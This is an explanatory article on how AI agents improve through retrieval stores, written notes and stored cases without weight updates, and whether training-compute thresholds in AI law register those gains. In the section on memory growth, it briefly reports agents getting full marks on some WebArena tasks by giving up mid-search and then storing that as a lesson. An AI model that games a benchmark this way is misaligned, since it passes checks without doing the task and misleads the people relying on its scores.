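# AI Capability Gained from Memory and Retrieval without Weight Updates, and What Compute Thresholds Can Register

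## What a frozen model, an external memory and a compute threshold are

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a search engine or a file editor. Training determines what the model itself has learned, but the agent can still improve afterward by saving notes, code and documents outside the model and reading them later. Several governments have begun to regulate the most powerful models, and their laws identify those models largely by the amount of computation used to train them, which stays the same however useful the agent's notes become.

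### The parts of an agent

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, and often has hundreds of billions of them. Given some text, the weights determine how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of tokens. A model whose weights no longer change is frozen, and most agents in use run on frozen models. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper about agents that store their own procedures, attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual retraining. Developers also can't access the weights of many models they build on, and an update that teaches a model one thing can damage something it already did well, as *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

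The context window is the text a model can read at one time while producing an answer. A frozen model can use information it did not learn in training only if that information appears as text in the window. Space in the window is limited, and the model recalls what is there less accurately as the window fills. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a programming guide for Claude, the model family of the AI company Anthropic, calls this "context rot". Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) therefore advises treating the choice of tokens as an engineering problem in its own right.

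The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model only produces text. When that text is a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and places its contents in the model's context window, and the model continues from there.

External memory is information that is stored outside the model's weights, persists between sessions and can return to the context window. It comes in roughly three kinds.

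- **Documents** are texts that usually existed before the agent did, such as manuals, contracts or a company's files. The agent searches them and reads the relevant parts.
- **Notes** are what the agent writes down about its own work: facts it has checked, plans, mistakes to avoid. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of the field, grade such records by how much processing they have had, from raw logs of what happened, through corrected versions, to general rules drawn from many episodes.
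- **Skills** are reusable procedures. In *Memento-Skills* each one is a folder with a written specification, prompts and helper scripts that the agent can run.

Real products mix these. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both instruction files that persist across sessions and an automatic memory where it saves what it learns, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*.

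### One agent in two sessions

He's guide builds a small research agent that compares eight organisms used to study ageing. The agent works from eight synthetic review articles of about 41,000 tokens each, or about 329,000 in total. It can search the articles, open them and record findings. In some runs it also has a memory tool that can view, create, edit, delete and rename files. The model determines when to use the tool, and the files are stored wherever the developer chooses.

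Suppose the first session begins with the task and a description of the tools in the window. The model outputs a request for the review on killifish, a small fish, and the harness puts the text in the window. From the review, the model infers that the killifish is the shortest-lived vertebrate, with a lifespan of four to six months. The agent can save this finding with the ordinary recording tool, which keeps it only until the session ends, or with the memory tool, which writes it to a file. When the session ends, the harness discards the window.

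The second session starts with a fresh context window. If the finding went only to the recording tool, the agent has to open the 41,000-token review again to recover it. If the finding was saved to a file, the agent can read it there in a sentence of perhaps thirty tokens and go straight on to a new question, such as which vertebrate would give the quickest result in a lifespan experiment. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the contents of a folder differ.

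### Why a change in memory changes behaviour

A little notation makes this exact. Write the agent's state as (θ, M_t), where θ stands for the weights and M_t for the contents of the external memory after t tasks. Wu and colleagues break each task into retrieval, an answer, feedback and a revision of the memory, and the revision fits on one line:

M_{t+1} = Update(M_t, E(q_t, y_t, r_t)), with θ unchanged.

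Here q_t is the task, y_t is what the agent did, r_t is the feedback it got, and E is the step that extracts a lesson from the three. M_t tends to grow, though an update can also merge, correct or delete entries.

The model never reads M_t as a whole. Luo and colleagues separate the full store from the part that the agent retrieves for the task at hand, and only that part enters the window. *Memento-Skills* expresses the consequence as a sum over the stored items c:

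π(a | s, M_t) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M_t) · p(a | s, c).

The left side is the agent's policy, the probability that it takes action a in situation s. On the right, p is the frozen model's probability of taking that action after reading item c, and μ is the probability that retrieval selects item c. Freezing the weights fixes p, but μ and the list of items in the sum can still change. Suppose a model turns left with probability 0.9 after reading one note and 0.1 after reading another. Replacing the first note with the second reverses the agent's behaviour, although p is the same function as before. A change in memory has no effect if retrieval never selects the new item, or if the model acts the same way with it as without it.

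A case from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) comes close to this swap. Anthropic had Claude play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder of notes it could read and write. Part of the route runs through a mountain from west to east, and near the western entrance a one-way ledge drops the player back onto the road already travelled. Claude used a nearby building as its landmark but wrongly noted that it stood on the eastern side. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Claude then walked out of the building, recorded the mountain as finished and fell off the ledge. With that note in its folder, it fell back three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached the city beyond the mountain.

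Anthropic then ran a consolidation step, which it calls "dreaming", between sessions on the folder with the wrong note. Claude compared its notes with the record of what had happened, found the error and rewrote the note. Starting from the corrected folder, it walked back to the mountain and eventually reached the city. The two playthroughs show how a false sentence in M_t can steer a long series of actions and how little work it can take to correct, but they are too few to show how often such a correction helps, because a model's choices vary by chance from run to run. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, says the advantage of external memory over retraining is that people can inspect the memory, correct it and roll it back. He adds that updating the weights may do more to build general skills.

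### What does not count as external memory

Anthropic leaves three kinds of learning out of its definition of agent memory, as 机器之心 reports.

The first exclusion is any change to the weights. Fine-tuning a model on its own past mistakes may improve it on the same tasks as a good set of notes would, but fine-tuning changes the weights θ and uses training compute.

This report also excludes learning within a single session. A model that sees three worked examples in its context window will often solve a fourth problem in the same style, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless that information was saved outside the window.

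Compaction is easy to confuse with note-taking because both produce a shorter text. When a session grows too long for the context window, the harness has the conversation condensed into a summary, and work continues from there. In He's guide, compaction starts automatically when the conversation passes a set length, 150,000 tokens by default, and it covers the whole conversation, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool results. It lets the current job continue, whereas a memory note is something the agent chose to keep for later jobs.

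AAIF's *Agent memory* has a looser definition, which includes any information or execution state that outlasts a single call to the model and that the agent can use later, so a saved conversation qualifies. Anthropic's definition is narrower in another respect, since it covers only knowledge that Claude gained from experience, and would exclude a library of manuals that somebody else supplied. For compute thresholds, the origin of the text matters less than whether it accumulates across sessions and whether it leaves θ unchanged. Manuals, notes and skills meet both conditions. Fine-tuning changes θ, and a lesson that ends with its session doesn't accumulate. Compaction is the hardest case to classify, because an agent that keeps summarising and continuing could extend one "session" over weeks, and its summary would then serve much the same purpose as a memory file.

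### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

Running a model costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, because each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training costs about 6. The model first processes the token, which takes the same 2. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

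training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
running compute ≈ 2 × N per token

Both are approximations that leave out the work of relating each token to the others in the window, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N should be the number used per token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Running it takes 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so reading the killifish review takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. The agent could read that review about a billion times before using as much compute as the training run. Reading the thirty-token note instead takes less than a thousandth of the compute needed to read the review. In that example, memory lets the agent do more while reducing the compute needed to run it.

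A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations above which legal duties begin or the law presumes a risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act, for example, and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. Legislators wanted to regulate dangerous capability, but capability can't be tested until a model exists. Training compute was an attractive proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts, by putting the planned model size (N) and amount of training data (D) into the formula. There was also some evidence for the proxy, since models trained with more compute had generally turned out more capable.

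The other attraction was that a high threshold applies to few developers. If a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about 140 million dollars. Very few organisations spend that much on one model, so a law can place heavy duties on them and leave universities and small companies alone. Better chips and lower prices reduce this cost over time, but a high threshold can still apply to only a few developers.

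Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that a model's abilities are largely settled when training ends. That was a reasonable simplification for a model that answered one question and stored nothing, but it is less obviously right for an agent that has been saving files for a year. The quantity 6 × N × D depends on the model's size and the amount of training text, and neither changes when the agent saves a file. It remains to be asked whether anything counted under the law changes when θ is fixed and M_t grows.

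## Retrieving from a store of documents

Documents are the easiest external memory to supply in bulk. A developer can give an agent a library of manuals or a copy of Wikipedia before the agent has done any work. Answering from such a store is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). No context window holds a whole library, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the few pages the model should read.

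### Finding the right passage

The standard method turns text into numbers and compares the numbers. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the steps for CompactDS, its store of 639 million web pages, books, papers and forum posts.

1. A program splits every document into passages of 256 words, which makes 1.9 billion passages.
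2. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. This step happens once, before anyone asks a question.
3. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector q. The search program multiplies q by each passage's vector p_i, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, q · p_i. It keeps the k passages with the highest scores.
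4. The harness puts those passages into the context window, followed by the question. Lyu and colleagues used three or ten passages and placed the best one last, next to the question.

If vectors had only two numbers, a question about how long killifish live might be represented as (0.9, 0.1), a passage on short-lived fish as (0.8, 0.2), and a passage on fishing boats as (0.1, 0.9). The passage on short-lived fish scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and the one on boats scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The passage on short-lived fish ranks higher even if it never uses the word "killifish".

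CompactDS's full-size vectors would take up more than five terabytes of memory, so Lyu and colleagues search in two stages. The first stage uses compressed vectors, which fit on one large server but give only approximate scores. The second rescores a shortlist from the first, using exact vectors from a stronger encoder. The whole search takes less than a second.

Keyword search is older and still common. It ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so it works well for names and part numbers. Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results.

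### Letting the model search

A single search often fails on a question with several stages. For example, finding where a film's director was born requires one search to identify the director and another to find the birthplace. In agentic search, the model itself writes a query, reads the results, writes a better query or opens a whole document, and stops when it has enough to answer.

*RAG Complexity Is a Bet Against the Model* (Arye, 2026) describes a small retrieval system built at Tiger Data, which sells the database that the system uses. Claude gets one table of passages and one tool for searching it by meaning, keyword or exact string. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, this setup answered 41.8% exactly right, against 33% for the published system Arye compares it with. Arye also argues that newer models now do much of the work that once required elaborate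 retrieval software, so a good deal of the score is probably due to Claude.

The effect of the search method can be hard to predict. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Subbiah, 2026) compared exact text search with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories. Exact text search was generally more accurate, but the scores also depended strongly on the harness, even when the conversations were identical. Searching repeatedly isn't always better than searching once. Using the model QwQ 32B, Lyu and colleagues found that a single search of CompactDS matched or beat an agentic web-search system on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

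### From nearest neighbours to a trillion tokens

Researchers were asking whether a store could take the place of training well before there were useful agents. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, tested the idea with a method they named kNN-LM, which changes the model's predictions directly and puts no retrieved text in the context window. For every token in a collection of text, they stored the model's internal vector for the words leading up to it, k_i, together with the token itself, v_i. To predict the next token y after some new text x, the system computes the vector f(x), finds the stored vectors nearest to it and lets their tokens vote:

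p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ_{i: v_i = y} exp(−d(k_i, f(x)))

p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here d is the distance between two vectors, so closer neighbours count for more. The second line mixes the neighbours' vote, with weight λ, and the model's own probability, p_LM. If λ is 0.25 and the right word has a probability of 0.1 from the model and 0.8 from the neighbours, its probability in the mixture is 0.275.

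Khandelwal and colleagues then compared storing text with training on it. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and the same kind of model trained on about 3 billion tokens scored 15.17. When the first model was given a store made from the 3 billion tokens, it scored 13.73. A store of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the model trained on all 3 billion, and the gains had not levelled off at 3 billion. Building the store took one forward pass over the text, which by the 2N and 6N rules uses a third of the compute of one training pass.

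Some of kNN-LM's benefit had little to do with memory. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that when the store holds only the model's training text, combining the outputs of two parts of the network recovers 55% of the improvement without retrieval. This objection is weaker for the 3-billion-token result, because the small model was not trained on most of that text. A fairer objection is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the store helped most with names, facts and near-copies of stored sentences.

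*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) presents RETRO, a model that looks up similar text for every 64-token chunk and feeds it into extra layers of the network. RETRO has at most about 7 billion parameters, 25 times fewer than GPT-3, but performed comparably to it on the Pile, a broad collection of text. Because a store of trillions of tokens can contain test passages, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the overlap and concluded that the gains came partly from copying and partly from more general use of the retrieved text.

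Atlas (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) has 11 billion parameters. With 64 training examples, it correctly answered 42.4% of Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, and beat the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM by almost three percentage points.

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built an open store of 1.4 trillion tokens and gave existing models access to it. The score of Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, rose from 64.1% to 77.0% on trivia questions and from 26.6% to 34.6% on Natural Questions. With fewer than 100 billion stored tokens, it outscored the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on both. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, its score rose only from 45.8% to 49.3%. The smaller model did not overtake the larger one on MMLU with any store.

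### What costs training compute

These systems differ in whether the model was trained to use retrieved text, which matters for a compute threshold because that training changes θ. RETRO and Atlas both got their results from models trained this way. RETRO's designers usually trained it from scratch, though they could also add retrieval to a finished model with some further training. Izacard and colleagues found that training the retriever and the language model together was crucial. This required extra computation, because each change to the retriever makes the stored vectors out of date. In one of their examples, recomputing the vectors of 37 million documents every thousand steps adds about 30% to the training compute.

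Training a model to use a store is separate from enlarging the store afterwards. Borgeaud and colleagues let RETRO search 600 billion tokens during training and 1.75 trillion during evaluation, and found that the bigger store improved its predictions. kNN-LM and the models that Shao and colleagues tested needed no training for retrieval. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, also treats training with a store separately from the store itself.

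Adding documents takes some computation because the encoder has to process them. Shao and colleagues used an encoder with 177 million parameters, so a forward pass over 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 2 × (1.77 × 10⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 120 times as much. Even if a regulator counted the encoder's computation, it would add only one twenty-thousandth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs.

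Agentic search is less clearly separate from training. Lyu and colleagues distinguish systems that only instruct a model to search from systems that train it to search, typically by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that succeeds as the model practises. This practice uses training compute, but afterwards the model can search any store its owner builds.

### How much a bigger store adds

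Shao and colleagues saw performance rise with store size "without obvious saturation", which would make a growing library a steady source of new ability. More recent work suggests that most of the gain comes early. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied both the training text and the store. They fitted this law:

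L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · (D/(10N))^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L is the model's loss on the correct answer, where lower is better, and P is the loss without retrieval. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of stored tokens. The remaining symbols are constants that Singh and colleagues fitted separately for each benchmark. Because R is inside a logarithm, each doubling of a large store adds about the same small gain. At the median, a store with one token per parameter already gave 91% of the largest gain they observed, and making it up to twenty times larger added little.

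The two findings are compatible, since a curve can keep rising while getting much flatter. Singh and colleagues also found that 72–92% of the gain remained when the store held only text the model had trained on, so retrieval mostly gave the model easier access to information it had already seen in training. This is some evidence against endless growth, but it depends on the questions. General exams cover material that is all over the public web. A company's own files or an unpublished laboratory protocol were never in the training data, so for questions about them nearly all of the benefit would come from new information.

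Whether larger models gain less from retrieval depends on the measure. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models, but it raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger and longer-trained models. Singh and colleagues tested models only up to 3 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may behave differently.

### Facts and reasoning

For years the usual view was that retrieval helps a model recall facts but does little for reasoning. Two 2025 studies tested this with the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) built their store from common open training sets, while Lyu and colleagues used CompactDS as theirs.

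| Benchmark | What it asks | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1.5% | 74.0% | Fang and colleagues |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 71.6% | 77.7% | Fang and colleagues |
| MMLU Pro | Harder exams with ten options | 39.8% | 53.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 46.9% | 55.9% | Lyu and colleagues |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 30.6% | 34.8% | Fang and colleagues |

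Retrieval still helps by far the most on factual questions, but the improvements in mathematics and on the harder exams are too large to dismiss. Earlier studies missed them partly because their stores held the wrong documents. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a store of mathematical text alone raised the MATH score to 52.7%, Wikipedia raised it to 48.4%, and computer code lowered it to 44.7%.

Leaked answers explain some of the gain. Fang and colleagues found 32% of a 500-question sample of MATH in the open datasets they used. The gain shrank when they removed the overlapping text, but a meaningful part remained. The science result is less reliable. In Lyu and colleagues' version of the GPQA test, the biology score fell from 47.4% to 39.7% with three retrieved passages and returned to 47.4% with ten. The full set has only 448 questions, so a few answers can move a subject's score by several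 points.

It is less clear how retrieval helps with reasoning. A passage might supply a formula or worked method that the model then applies. Fang and colleagues suggest that the longer context may also give the model room for extra processing. Results on high-school physics support the first explanation, since their 6.4-billion-parameter model gained 16.9 points from the full store but only 5.7 from a subset about the size of its training data. Across MMLU, retrieval matched the gain from about five times the training compute on average, but only 2.9 times for their largest model. Adding the table's gains to the score of a much stronger model would therefore be a mistake.

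### How retrieval fails

Sometimes the store contains the right passage but the search misses it. To see how often this matters, Shao and colleagues retrieved 500 documents per question and compared two ways of choosing three to show the model. One was an ordinary reranker, a second network that processes the question and each document together. The other was an "oracle" that was given the correct answer and favoured documents containing it. The oracle did notably better, so the retrieved documents included useful ones that the reranker had not chosen.

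A search can also return a passage that is out of date, since a stored document stays wrong until somebody notices and corrects it. An old rule and its replacement are about the same subject, so their vectors are close together, and the inner product doesn't favour the newer one. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Having the latest entry override earlier ones didn't help either.

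A model may also fail to use the passages it retrieves. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the weaker Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU even with retrieval, although they improved on simple factual questions where they only had to copy the answer. Fang and colleagues found that adding retrieval changed 28.1% of a model's MMLU answers, while roughly doubling its size changed 39.7%. They infer that where retrieval doesn't help, the model is more often ignoring the passages than being misled by them.

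Stronger reader models have a subtler version of this problem. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents on tasks they could solve only by applying a stored rule that the request never mentioned. Zhang's own simple memory system retrieved the rule, but the model often didn't act on it. Displaying the rule more prominently closed most of the gap.

### Searching the agent's own logs

An agent's past sessions are documents too, and the same search tools work on them. Many memory products instead have a model pick out facts from each conversation and store only those. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), published by the software company Hatchery on 2 December, argues that this discards information before anyone knows what the next task will need. Hatchery let agents query the full record of their own past events with text search and the database language SQL. Kumar reports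 that these agents matched or beat specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that results improved with stronger models. With strong models, consolidation of the kind Anthropic calls "dreaming" gave no improvement over querying the full record.

This is a vendor's test of a design it advocates, but other researchers have found similar results for simple retrieval. Luo (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, found that plain retrieval over raw conversation history ranked first in six of seven settings, by margins of 0.13 to 5.53 points. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, ran 11 memory systems on three benchmarks with three models, and 90 of the 99 results were below those of plain retrieval. The specialised systems answered some questions that plain retrieval got wrong, but they usually missed more that it got right.

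Most of this evidence comes from questions about earlier conversations, where access to the transcript is bound to help. According to *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), a system that does best on one kind of record may not do best on another, such as code sessions or browser logs. In Zhang's tests of how well systems apply what they have stored, no design was best at everything. Systems that saved single facts were best at following rules, and Zhang's system, which kept summaries of whole blocks of conversation, was best at picking up a pattern from examples.

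For programming, the logs may add nothing. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports "zero performance benefit" on software tasks from letting agents search their old transcripts, provided they had other sources of context. theahura's company had built a product on the opposite assumption, so the result went against its commercial interest. theahura recommends keeping the finished work but not the intermediate work.

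## Learning from past attempts through written notes

An agent that keeps only raw logs has to work out what they mean every time it reads them. It can instead write down a lesson after each task, while it still knows how the task turned out. A lesson takes far fewer tokens to read than a transcript and applies more directly to the next task. But a wrong lesson can do more harm than a wrong line in a log, because later sessions follow it as advice.

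### The loop

Most systems of this kind run the same loop. For a task q_t and a memory M_t:

1. The harness selects a few entries from M_t that look relevant to q_t and puts them in the context window.
2. The frozen model attempts the task and leaves a record of its actions.
3. A test, a person or another call to a model judges the outcome.
4. A model reads the record and the verdict and writes a lesson.
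5. The harness stores the lesson.
6. A model compares the lesson with older entries, merges duplicates and deletes advice that the new evidence contradicts. The result is M_{t+1}.

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent working on GitLab, a website where programmers share code. The agent had to create a private project called "planner" and add two colleagues to it, and it succeeded in only one of eight attempts. One obstacle was a link on the project's front page labelled "Invite team members and collaborators", which opens a help page instead of adding anyone. Afterwards the system saved an entry explaining where the link leads, how to send a real invitation, and how to confirm that each person appears in the member list. On each of four similar tasks, an agent without memory failed all eight attempts, while the agent that read the entry succeeded in all eight.

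One short note therefore accounts for 32 successes. This is close to an ideal case, because the later tasks contained the same obstacle on the same website. It is harder to write notes that help with less similar tasks, and to keep bad notes from accumulating.

### From a retry to a notebook

In Reflexion (2023), the agent writes a comment on its failed attempt and reads it before trying again. These comments are mainly used to retry the same task. ExpeL (2024) turns many attempts into general rules for new tasks, and can later revise or remove a rule. ReasoningBank (2025) stores reasoning strategies as separate items, and one version compares several attempts at the same task. According to Song and colleagues, ReasoningBank's published code adds new items without merging or pruning old ones.

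Other designs from 2025 keep a single document. With Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model keeps a sheet of strategies and code snippets and updates it as it works through a series of problems. ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) divides such a document into small entries and edits them separately, because a model that repeatedly rewrites a long text tends to lose details. Training-Free GRPO adapts a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to one question and adjusts the weights toward the better ones. The training-free version keeps θ fixed and has a model describe in words why the better answers were better, then adds the description to the context window.

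When Song and colleagues ran ReasoningBank's official code on current models, it helped very little. They used WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Across four models and both benchmarks, ReasoningBank scored 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points higher than an agent with no memory. Its SWE-bench results varied by about two points between complete runs, so the differences could be chance. Agent Workflow Memory, which saves recurring routines, did slightly worse than no memory on WebArena with all four models. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival system, though on WebArena they let both methods use the official outcomes and reference answers to build their memories.

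Song and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment that gives a more basic reason to doubt these notes. Zhao and colleagues replaced the condensed lessons in several memory systems with meaningless symbols, and the agents' success rates did not consistently fall. If an agent does as well with a string of symbols as with a lesson, the lesson can't be what helps it. One explanation Zhao and colleagues identified is that many lessons are too general to change what the model does.

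### Memento and the choice of a past case

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores the attempt itself instead of a written lesson. Each stored case c_i is a triple (s_i, a_i, r_i), where s_i is the task, a_i is the plan the agent followed, and r_i is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The bank of cases, M, grows by one after each task. For a new task s, the agent's policy is the sum from the first section, with the cases in M as the stored items. The frozen model's part of that sum is fixed, so the system can learn only μ(c | s, M), the probability of choosing case c. *Memento* treats choosing a case as an action that earns a reward, and Q(s, M, c) is the reward the agent can expect if it reads case c.

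Always choosing the case with the highest estimated Q would be risky early on. The agent would keep reading the same few cases and never discover whether others were better. The objective therefore adds a bonus for spreading the choices out. In simplified form, μ should maximise

Σ_c μ(c) · [Q(c) − α log μ(c)],

where α sets the size of the bonus. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 and setting the derivative to zero gives log μ(c) = Q(c)/α + a constant, and therefore

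μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, M, c)/α) / Σ_{c'} exp(Q(s, M, c')/α).

Suppose the memory holds two cases, with Q values of 0.8 and 0.2. If α is 0.2, the agent chooses the better case 95% of the time. If α is 1, it chooses that case only 65% of the time, so it learns more about the other one.

The remaining job is to estimate Q. Memento's planner consults its cases once for each task, so Q reduces to the probability that the task succeeds after the planner has read case c. A small neural network with two layers estimates this probability from the task and the case. After each task, the system trains that network to reduce the loss

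L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c)).

If the network predicted success with probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 if the agent succeeded and 2.3 if it failed. After a failure, training lowers the network's estimate for that case. When the system is in use, it retrieves the cases with the highest Q values instead of sampling at random. Zhou and colleagues also built a simpler version with no learned Q, which retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one.

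So Memento trains some weights, but not the language model's. If the small network has a million parameters and is trained once on each of 3,000 cases, the training takes about 6 × 10⁶ × 3,000 = 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs. The 400-billion-parameter model in the first section uses over forty times as much compute to process a single token.

### What the cases added

In the full system, a planner (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) reads the retrieved cases and divides the task into steps. A second model, the executor, carries out each step using tools to search the web, open pages and run code. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of adding these parts one at a time on three benchmarks: short factual questions (SimpleQA), expert questions in many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and a collection of seven sets of open questions (DeepResearcher). A language model graded the answers.

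| Parts of the agent | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 21.5% | 8.7% | 62.8% |
| With web search and other tools | 84.8% | 15.8% | 60.7% |
| With a planner as well | 89.7% | 17.4% | 72.2% |
| With stored cases as well | 95.0% | 24.4% | 80.4% |

The cases added 5.3, 7.0 and 8.2 points. They helped much more than the planner did on the academic questions. The agent needed very few of them. In a separate test on DeepResearcher, reading one case raised the score from 72.2% to 77.9%. Reading four gave 78.5%, and reading 32 gave 78.1%.

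Zhou and colleagues tested whether cases help on unfamiliar questions by filling the bank from four of the seven question sets and testing the agent on the other three. The four most relevant cases improved the results by 4.7 to 9.6 points. This is the best evidence in the paper that the agent learned something general, because it could not have stored the answers. However, the test sets still involved the same broad kind of task, answering questions by searching the web.

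Memento's most quoted result is 87.88% on the validation part of GAIA, a benchmark of 450 questions that can take up to 50 steps each. The agent started with an empty memory and went through the questions three times, and a question counted as solved if any of the three attempts was right. By the second pass, the memory could hold the agent's earlier attempt at the same question, marked as a success or a failure. With one attempt per question, the same pair of models scored 70.91% overall, though on GAIA's hardest level it scored 61.54% under both methods. The test-set score of 79.40% is more informative about transfer, since the agent had only the cases from the validation questions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the cases from that of the planner and tools.

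Memento's learning curve is even less impressive. Over five rounds on DeepResearcher, accuracy rose from 80.46% to 85.44% with cases and the learned Q, but it also rose from 78.65% to 84.47% without any cases. The advantage of having cases shrank from 1.8 points to 1.0, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.2 points in the table. After five rounds, the learned Q scored only about 0.6 points higher than plain similarity search. Zhou and colleagues attribute the flattening to having only about 3,000 training examples, so that the bank soon contains most of what can be learned from them.

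### When more notes make an agent worse

Adding cases to a memory bank without ever removing any assumes that extra cases do no harm. To test how memory systems hold up over a long run, Song and colleagues gave agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the same sequence of 450 programming tasks. At several points they tested each agent on the first 50 tasks again and on 50 tasks it had never seen, without letting the tests alter its memory.

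ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory both beat the agent without memory at first, but their scores fell as they stored more, and eventually both did worse than that agent. They fell below it sooner on unseen tasks than on old ones. The study of changing facts in the previous section found a similar result for a memory that only grew, but there the notes had become wrong because the world had changed. In this experiment, the growth of the store was enough by itself to lower scores.

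Song and colleagues offer two explanations. Only a few entries fit in the context window, so adding new ones can keep good advice from being retrieved. Some entries are also wrong from the start, and the agent repeats the mistake each time it retrieves them. This can happen even when the final answer was correct, because the method may have been unsound. In some WebArena tasks, for example, the right answer is that there is no result, so an agent can get full marks by giving up halfway through its search. If the harness saves that attempt as a success, the agent learns to give up in later sessions too.

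Song and colleagues' system, Hippo, deals with this by attempting each task eight times with the same model and the same retrieved notes. A language model acts as judge and checks both the outcome and the reasoning of each attempt. If an attempt fails, or succeeds without sound reasoning, the judge labels it a "surprise" and the system writes a reflection on what went wrong.

A model then compares the eight attempts. If most were sound, it writes cautions based on the errors in the rest. If only a few were sound, it looks for the decisions that set them apart. If the attempts split evenly, it writes both a strategy and a warning, and if all eight failed, it records the pattern of failure. If all eight were sound, the system doesn't change the memory.

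The new lesson then goes through consolidation. The system retrieves existing entries that resemble it, and a model decides which entries to add, Δ⁺, and which of the retrieved ones to delete, Δ⁻:

M_{t+1} = (M_t \ Δ⁻) ∪ Δ⁺

All other entries keep their exact wording. When two pieces of advice conflict, both may be right in different circumstances, so the new entries include the conditions under which each applies. Suppose the old advice is to read a shop's total sales from the summary page, and the new advice is to open every order. The system might replace the old note with advice to use the summary page unless some orders include refunds.

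After 400 of the programming tasks, Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. The better of the two other memory systems scored 24 points lower on the early tasks and 22 points lower on the unseen ones. By then Hippo held 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything scored 14 points lower than the full system on the early tasks and 16 points lower on the unseen ones, which is fairly direct evidence that consolidation matters over a long run.

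It matters less over the WebArena tasks, where Song and colleagues compared several ways of building the memory:

| How the agent builds and updates its memory | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Summarises each attempt separately, never revises | 61.3% |
| Compares attempts, never revises | 70.1% |
| Compares attempts, repeatedly rewrites old entries | 54.6% |
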